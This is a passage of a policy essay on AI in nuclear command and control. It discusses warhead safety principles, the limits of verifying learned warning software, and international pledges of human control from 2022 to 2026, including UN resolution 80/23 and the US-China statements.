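The first is isolation. A strong barrier around the parts that fire the detonators keeps out stray electricity from a crash, a short circuit or lightning. The only openings are switches called strong links, which block electricity until they receive the correct signal.

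The second is a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A strong link operates only after it receives the correct series of 24 pulses of two kinds, one of about 17 million possible patterns. Damaged wiring tends to produce steady or regular signals, so engineers chose irregular patterns, and the switch locks if a pulse is wrong. The pattern protects against accidents, so unlike the code in a permissive action link, it doesn't need to be secret. A second strong link can require a physical sign of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

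The third is to make the weapon fail safely. It contains weak links, such as capacitors, that stop working at a lower temperature than the strong links, so in a fire the weapon loses its ability to fire the detonators before its barriers give way.

### What carries over to learned software

Isolation and unique signals suit the part of the command system that sends orders. Designers can keep machine-learning software physically separate from the authentication codes and launch equipment, so that none of its outputs can become a valid order. The president's code already works somewhat like a unique signal, because it requires a deliberate human act. These barriers protect much less against bad advice, because warning software is useful only if it influences the president, and a president misled by it would still read out a valid code.

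Failing safely is harder for a warning system than for a warhead, which cannot explode once disabled. No state of a warning system is safe in every situation, because it might miss a real attack if it shuts down. The software could at least flag unfamiliar input and pass the raw data to officers.

The numerical standard is the hardest lesson to apply to AI. Warhead engineers can list hazards such as fire, impact, lightning and flooding, then burn or crush components to see how they behave. Nobody can list the hazards for a trained network in this way, because it can fail on an input that looks ordinary to people. In *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Washington research institute CSIS, MIT robotics researcher Andrew Fishberg explains why testing can't make up for the missing list. Human driving causes roughly one death per million hours. Showing that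 a self-driving car is 1,000 times safer would take about a billion hours on the road, or more than 110,000 years of continuous driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the software.

Fishberg prefers formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of the system always meets a stated requirement. He compares this with building a bridge, where engineers calculate how much load it can carry from the known properties of steel instead of adding trucks until it collapses. If a sensor in the verified system is later replaced, engineers only have to show that the new one meets the proof's assumptions. But a proof is only as good as its model and requirements, which was also the objection to proving missile-defence software correct in the 1980s. Fishberg's scale of automation shows where he thinks such proofs could help.

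| Level | What the software does | Fishberg's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raises an alert when a signal crosses a fixed threshold | Long experience and an established safety culture |
| 1 | Finds learned patterns in sensor data | Strong proofs possible, though the methods are new |
| 2 | Summarizes information | No comparable proof; may distort what the operator knows |
| 3 | Recommends actions | May also steer the operator towards a plan |
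| 4 | Gathers information and recommends actions for a person to approve | The person may become a rubber stamp |
| 5 | Launches without a person | An error could start a nuclear war |

The distinction between levels 1 and 2 is useful, but Fishberg is too optimistic about level 1. Engineers might prove that sensor noise below a certain size can never turn "no launch" into "launch", but they cannot prove that the software will recognize every attack and reject every harmless event, because nobody can write that requirement as a formula.

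At level 2 and above, people may disagree about what the software should do. Fishberg cites a theorem that an imperfect classifier cannot equalize every kind of error between two groups if the event is more common in one than in the other. Suppose software detects 90 per cent of real preparations for an attack and wrongly reports them in 10 per cent of other crises. If one rival prepares an attack in one crisis out of ten and another in one out of 100, warnings about the first are right half the time and warnings about the second only 8 per cent of the time. Engineers could make the warnings equally reliable, but only by accepting different error rates for the two countries. Someone has to choose between equal reliability and equal error rates, and the president should know which they chose.

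### When safeguards cause accidents

More checks do not always make a system safer. Scott Sagan, whose work on false alarms drew on normal-accidents theory, gives an example from Greenland. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 flying near the Thule warning radar so that the crew could report whether silence from the base meant an attack or a broken link. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board, and the bomber crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar and cut its communications, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack, the kind of misunderstanding the flights were meant to prevent.

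In later work Sagan described three ways in which backups can backfire. They can share a hidden fault or interfere with each other, people can relax because they expect someone else to catch the error, and managers can use the added safety to justify going faster. The first problem limits how many backups are worth having. Suppose each safeguard misses a dangerous error 10 per cent of the time, but also has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster itself. With *n* safeguards, the total risk is roughly:

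0.1ⁿ + n × 0.001

| Safeguards | Approximate risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 0.50% |

In this invented case, the fourth safeguard makes things slightly worse. Using one AI program to check another could backfire in all three ways. The two might have learned from the same data, officers might stop checking the result, and commanders might think the programs' agreement justifies shortening the procedure. Before adding such a program, engineers should therefore test whether it makes the whole system, including the people who use it, safer.

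### Fail-safe reviews and a framework for AI

A fail-safe review independently examines how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. A review led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick in the early 1990s prompted the United States to put coded locks on its submarine missiles. In the defence law for 2022, Congress ordered the Pentagon to commission a new independent review of weapons, command systems and warning systems. Little about its results is public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it examined AI.

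Isabelle Williams wrote the Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 call for reviews that account for AI. She thinks two more assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that engineers can test a technology adequately, and that human judgment remains central. She also observes that people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review would therefore need both kinds of specialist, and it would have to cover AI in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations as well as in launch procedures.

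*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes assessing each AI tool before it enters service. The assessment would cover false statements that a model presents with confidence, users' overreliance on the model, and attacks on the software or its training data. Testers would use data, possibly secret, that resembles what the tool would process in service. They would observe operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks to see how the software and its users responded. Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's main AI office would then apply it.

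Testing the operators together with the software is the best part of the plan, because many of the dangers come from how the two interact. But FAS proposes no maximum failure rate like the one for warheads, and without one, officials under pressure to modernize could record a risk and accept it. Strategic Command would also help judge tools it wants to use, so an independent reviewer with the power to delay a tool would be a stronger check. Since nobody can prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate for learned software, that reviewer could require developers to show that even if the software were completely wrong, a mistaken launch would still take several independent failures.

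## Pledges of human control and proposals to restrict AI, 2018 to 2026

Since 2022 several nuclear-armed states have promised, though not by treaty, that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Some of these promises cover only the decision to fire, while others also cover the warnings and advice that inform it.

| Pledge | What people must control | Includes advice to the leader? |
|---|---|---|
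| American, British and French paper, July 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence law, December 2024 | The actions that carry out the president's decision | No |
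| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole nuclear command system | Yes |
| India, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as the US Treasury secretary described it | Major military action | Unclear |

### From a commission's advice to a shared sentence

The American pledge began with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. In 2021 it recommended that the United States publicly declare that only people may authorize nuclear use, and ask Russia and China to do the same. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate this as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". He wants AI used throughout warning and detection, but wants the president to decide whether to use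 nuclear weapons.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised more than that, because it also covered actions critical to "informing" the president. But it referred to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it is unclear whether the promise covers strikes in the middle of a nuclear war. McGuire thinks AI might make many decisions once nuclear weapons are in flight, possibly including some about further use.

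The joint paper with Britain and France covers all "sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons, so it does not have this gap. The Pentagon finished a classified version of the American review in March 2022, and the joint paper came out in July, three months before the review's public version. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms-control official, however, recalled that the two allies adopted the commitment after the review.

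Both documents are statements of policy, which a later government can drop without its legislature's approval. The three governments repeated the promise at the United Nations in October 2025, nine months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, but a Pentagon official described a narrower policy in February 2026.

American diplomats had trouble getting other countries to join a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They included the pledge in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the final version that November left it out. About 60 countries endorsed similar wording at a conference in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not endorse it.

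Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Each government published its own account of the meeting. Both accounts affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for developing military AI prudently and responsibly. The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and the governments did not sign a joint document. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, but after two years of effort he considered it a win that the same sentence appeared in both accounts. McGuire added that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

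The sentence also does not specify who must decide. Perimeter, as Valery Yarynich described it, would meet the requirement because duty officers in a bunker make the final choice. A president who approved a launch after reading only a machine-generated summary would also meet it.

In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence authorization law to make it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from commanders and the requirement that people act to carry out a president's decision. A president cannot repeal the provision alone, but it sets no penalty for violations and does not cover advice given before the president decides.

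### What the other nuclear states have promised

Russia has not joined the Western pledge of human control. Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a general UN text on military AI in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russian doctrine reserves the nuclear decision to the president, which amounts to a promise of human control if it holds in every circumstance, but Perimeter is a reason to doubt that it does.

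On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told a UN disarmament debate that India's position was that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but his principle applies only to the final decision.

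Pakistan has said that it keeps central control of its nuclear weapons, a pledge that concerns commanders more than machines. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 law contrasts with pledges of human control because it provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike, even if officers would carry it out by hand.

### The UN resolution of December 2025

Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. Mexico stressed when introducing the draft that it would cost nothing and create no new process, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions.

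No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

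The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other states how they put those policies into practice. The preamble mentions false outputs, automation bias and shorter decision times as dangers.

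General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind member states, although this one uses the word "demands". The text does not define control or oversight and provides no way to verify either. Its request for published policies may not apply to every nuclear-armed state, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the term "nuclear-weapon state" to the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The resolution would also allow AI in nuclear command, such as warning software based on machine learning, provided that people oversaw it.

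After the committee vote on 31 October, the three Western nuclear states explained in a joint statement that the draft did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025). The only benefits mentioned in the resolution do concern disarmament, such as help with verification, and it leaves out better warning or maintenance. But the three states also repeated their promise of human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. That promise is nearly as broad as the resolution, so adopting the text would have required little new from them beyond more openness.

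They may also have objected to the precedent. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it had supported the year before, and warned of a "global governance regime". Britain and France did not oppose that resolution, so they may not have shared the American objection. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained on the nuclear resolution. It cited the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

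Bjertén and Varella (2025) wrote in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that the votes of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signalled "grave danger". The votes suggest that nuclear-armed states do not want the General Assembly to set rules for their command systems. They are poor evidence that any of these states plans to automate a launch, since three of those that voted against restated their opposition to doing so.

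The companion resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first on military AI under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The Straits Times reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that month that weapons should stay under human control. Resolution 80/23 put the use of AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, when India made its statement. Press coverage of that session mentioned no vote on a successor text, but one may have taken place.

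### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years, and the three Western states presented their joint paper at the 2022 conference. The next conference ended on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed document. Perry World House notes that the chair could not get consensus even after cutting the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

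Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document, which closed off an obvious route to a common pledge on AI, although AI did not cause the treaty's troubles. The document requires consensus, so any member can block it. Even a successful clause on AI would have bound or persuaded only five of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty and North Korea says it has left.

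In October 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Japanese resolution that noted the failure and called on nuclear-weapon states to meet their disarmament obligations. The vote was 150 to 7, with China, Russia and North Korea among those opposed and the United States and France abstaining, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

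On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a four-point declaration. Its full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains nothing about AI. In the fourth point, the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the declaration to manage those risks, but noted that Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals. Even a promise to talk was a change, since China and the United States had last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023.

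The statement about AI came the next day, from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump and Xi had also met separately, and Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He used "SI", for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quote him at length, and his wording varied:

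- people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, while the others cover only major ones. A nuclear strike would surely count as major, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in these remarks on AI. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because a person who presses a button on a machine's advice is involved but may not be in control.

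The Chinese account is vaguer and mentions neither military operations nor nuclear weapons. Xi said that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that the governments had released no joint text and had not explained how they would enforce the commitment. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", also without details.

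The 2024 statement was narrower but is better documented, since both governments published the same sentence. The evidence for 2026 consists of one American official's description and a general Chinese remark compatible with it. Bessent had earlier worked with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, on a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That dialogue might give officials a place to agree on exact wording.

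### A ban on spending

The best-known American bill is the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues introduced in April 2023. It would forbid the government to spend money on using an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch, without "meaningful human control". Congress did not pass it.

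The bill's reference to targets makes it broader than the sentence that Biden and Xi endorsed. Vaddi described a possible future in which a president approves a general plan, such as destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find the launchers on their own. The bill would probably forbid this arrangement, in which a person decides to use nuclear weapons but software chooses some of the targets.

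Its definition of meaningful human control covers the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use, but not how well the person making these choices understands them. If software ranked the targets and an officer approved the list in seconds, lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition was met.

A spending ban would be easier to verify than an international agreement, because congressional committees and auditors with security clearances can examine secret budgets. They might still miss a forbidden function inside a larger program. The Pentagon would have little reason to cheat, since it already rejects autonomous launch. Opponents can argue that this policy makes the bill unnecessary, but a future administration would find a spending ban harder to abandon than a sentence in a policy document.

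In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on human responsibility for military AI and on protecting human skills. Frudd reports that neither had passed by November. In September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

McGuire would add a ban on fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems. He thinks these systems would benefit a country so little that a clear prohibition might be worth more. It would be difficult to distinguish such a system from an ordinary cruise missile, which also steers itself after launch. A workable ban might cover uncrewed weapons that can choose or change their target, or wait for long periods. Russia's Poseidon torpedo could fall under such a ban, so Russia has a reason to refuse it.

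### Keeping AI out of warning and advice

A ban on AI in warning and decision support would address the danger that a human leader makes a decision based on false information. The ban would have to define AI, and definitions based on the type of software work badly. For example, a radar's tracking program might use a fixed formula with one number that engineers fitted to past launches. Banning that program would be odd, but if it were exempted as signal processing, a developer could claim the same exemption for a much more complex learned filter.

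A rule about what the software does would be clearer. For example, states could agree that officers must see the satellite and radar results separately before any program combines them. This requirement would apply equally to learned software and software with fixed rules, which makes sense because either could hide a disagreement between the sensors.

Verification is the greatest weakness. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot photograph a program. Suppose that a country has 250 command systems, that one contains forbidden software, and that inspectors may examine 25 chosen at random. The chance that they examine the right one is:

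25 ÷ 250 = 10 per cent

Inspectors would also have to recognize the software, and its owner could replace it before they arrived and restore it afterwards. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to let a rival's experts read the code of their warning systems, because the experts would learn how to deceive or disable them.

Inspectors could avoid reading the code by recording a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole program. If the fingerprint were the same a year later, the program would almost certainly be unchanged. But the fingerprint would not reveal what the program did, and inspectors would need to be sure that the computer was running the version they had measured. Retraining a model would also change its fingerprint, even if the update was harmless.

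States would have a strong incentive to cheat on a complete ban, because it would cover learned filters and fault prediction. These uses also make a state's rivals safer by reducing its false alarms. To prevent the worst uses of AI in nuclear command, a complete ban would also give up some of the best.

### Red lines for cyberattacks

In September 2026 two members of a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts published proposals, The Straits Times reported. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or other strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should not, on its own, decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and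 healthcare.

Jiang asked for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two governments could not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Existing pledges have this problem. One government might think that a person has control if they can stop an attack in progress, while the other might require a person's approval before it begins.

Both governments would also have to agree on which targets are off limits. Including satellites and networks shared with conventional forces would restrict ordinary warfare, but excluding them would leave some of the most dangerous targets unprotected. Publishing any precise list would also help an attacker.

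A government whose AI crossed the red line could blame a malfunction, perhaps truthfully. The red line would work better if each state accepted responsibility for whatever its AI agents did, because blaming a malfunction would then help it less. States would still be tempted to let software move through an enemy's network without waiting for approval, since defenders might find it while it waited.

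As reported, Sisson's rule would still allow an attack on nuclear command if a person ordered it. A complete ban on such attacks would do more to protect the ability to retaliate, but it would conflict with American plans to disable missiles before launch. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms-control department, while several agencies in Washington share responsibility for it.

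### A narrow pledge or a broad one?

Supporters of a narrow pledge can point out that it is the only kind both the United States and China have accepted. The pledge is difficult to verify, but this matters less because few states would want to break it. Leaders generally want to keep the nuclear decision for themselves, and a secret automatic launch system deters nobody. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might automate retaliation to reassure itself, as Soviet engineers once proposed.

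Perry World House notes that governments have not yet formally renounced machine launch. A binding version of the narrow pledge would still be progress. It would rule out the kind of system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 and might make it politically harder for a later leader to build one.

Critics answer that such a system was never the most likely way for AI to contribute to a nuclear war. A mistaken summary, a merged sensor track or a false report about an enemy's launchers could mislead a president who had complete authority over the decision. The Arms Control Association has responded to this risk by calling for human control to be turned into operational safeguards. The critics are right about the main danger. Governments could also use a narrow pledge as an excuse to do nothing more.

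But the critics' argument does not require a verified international ban. Whatever its rivals do, a state makes itself less likely to launch by mistake if it tests its warning software, shows officers the original sensor data and trains them to reject bad summaries. It has little reason to cheat on such safeguards, except when they take up time it thinks it needs in an attack. The three Western states have already promised human involvement in "informing" their leaders, and they could publish what that means in practice without waiting for China or Russia.

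Agreements would still help, because each side has to judge how the other might react to a false alarm. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) argues that resolution 80/23 created a place to discuss this despite the opposition of nuclear-armed states. Perry World House thinks some common objections to agreements on AI are overstated. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so rules would not become obsolete as fast as the models do. Much of the technology is commercial, and some testing standards are already public, so governments could cite them without revealing secret programs.

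Some useful measures would not need to mention AI. *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the three powers that met in Shenzhen agree to notify each other before certain missile and space launches, and that China open a round-the-clock centre for urgent nuclear messages, like those in Washington and Moscow. A notice that reached the right officers would help them identify a harmless rocket, whether a person or a program had raised the alarm. Other states could also easily see whether a launch had gone unannounced. Russia already has notification agreements with both the United States and China. China has rejected calls for new ones, but it voluntarily warned the United States and other countries before its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.
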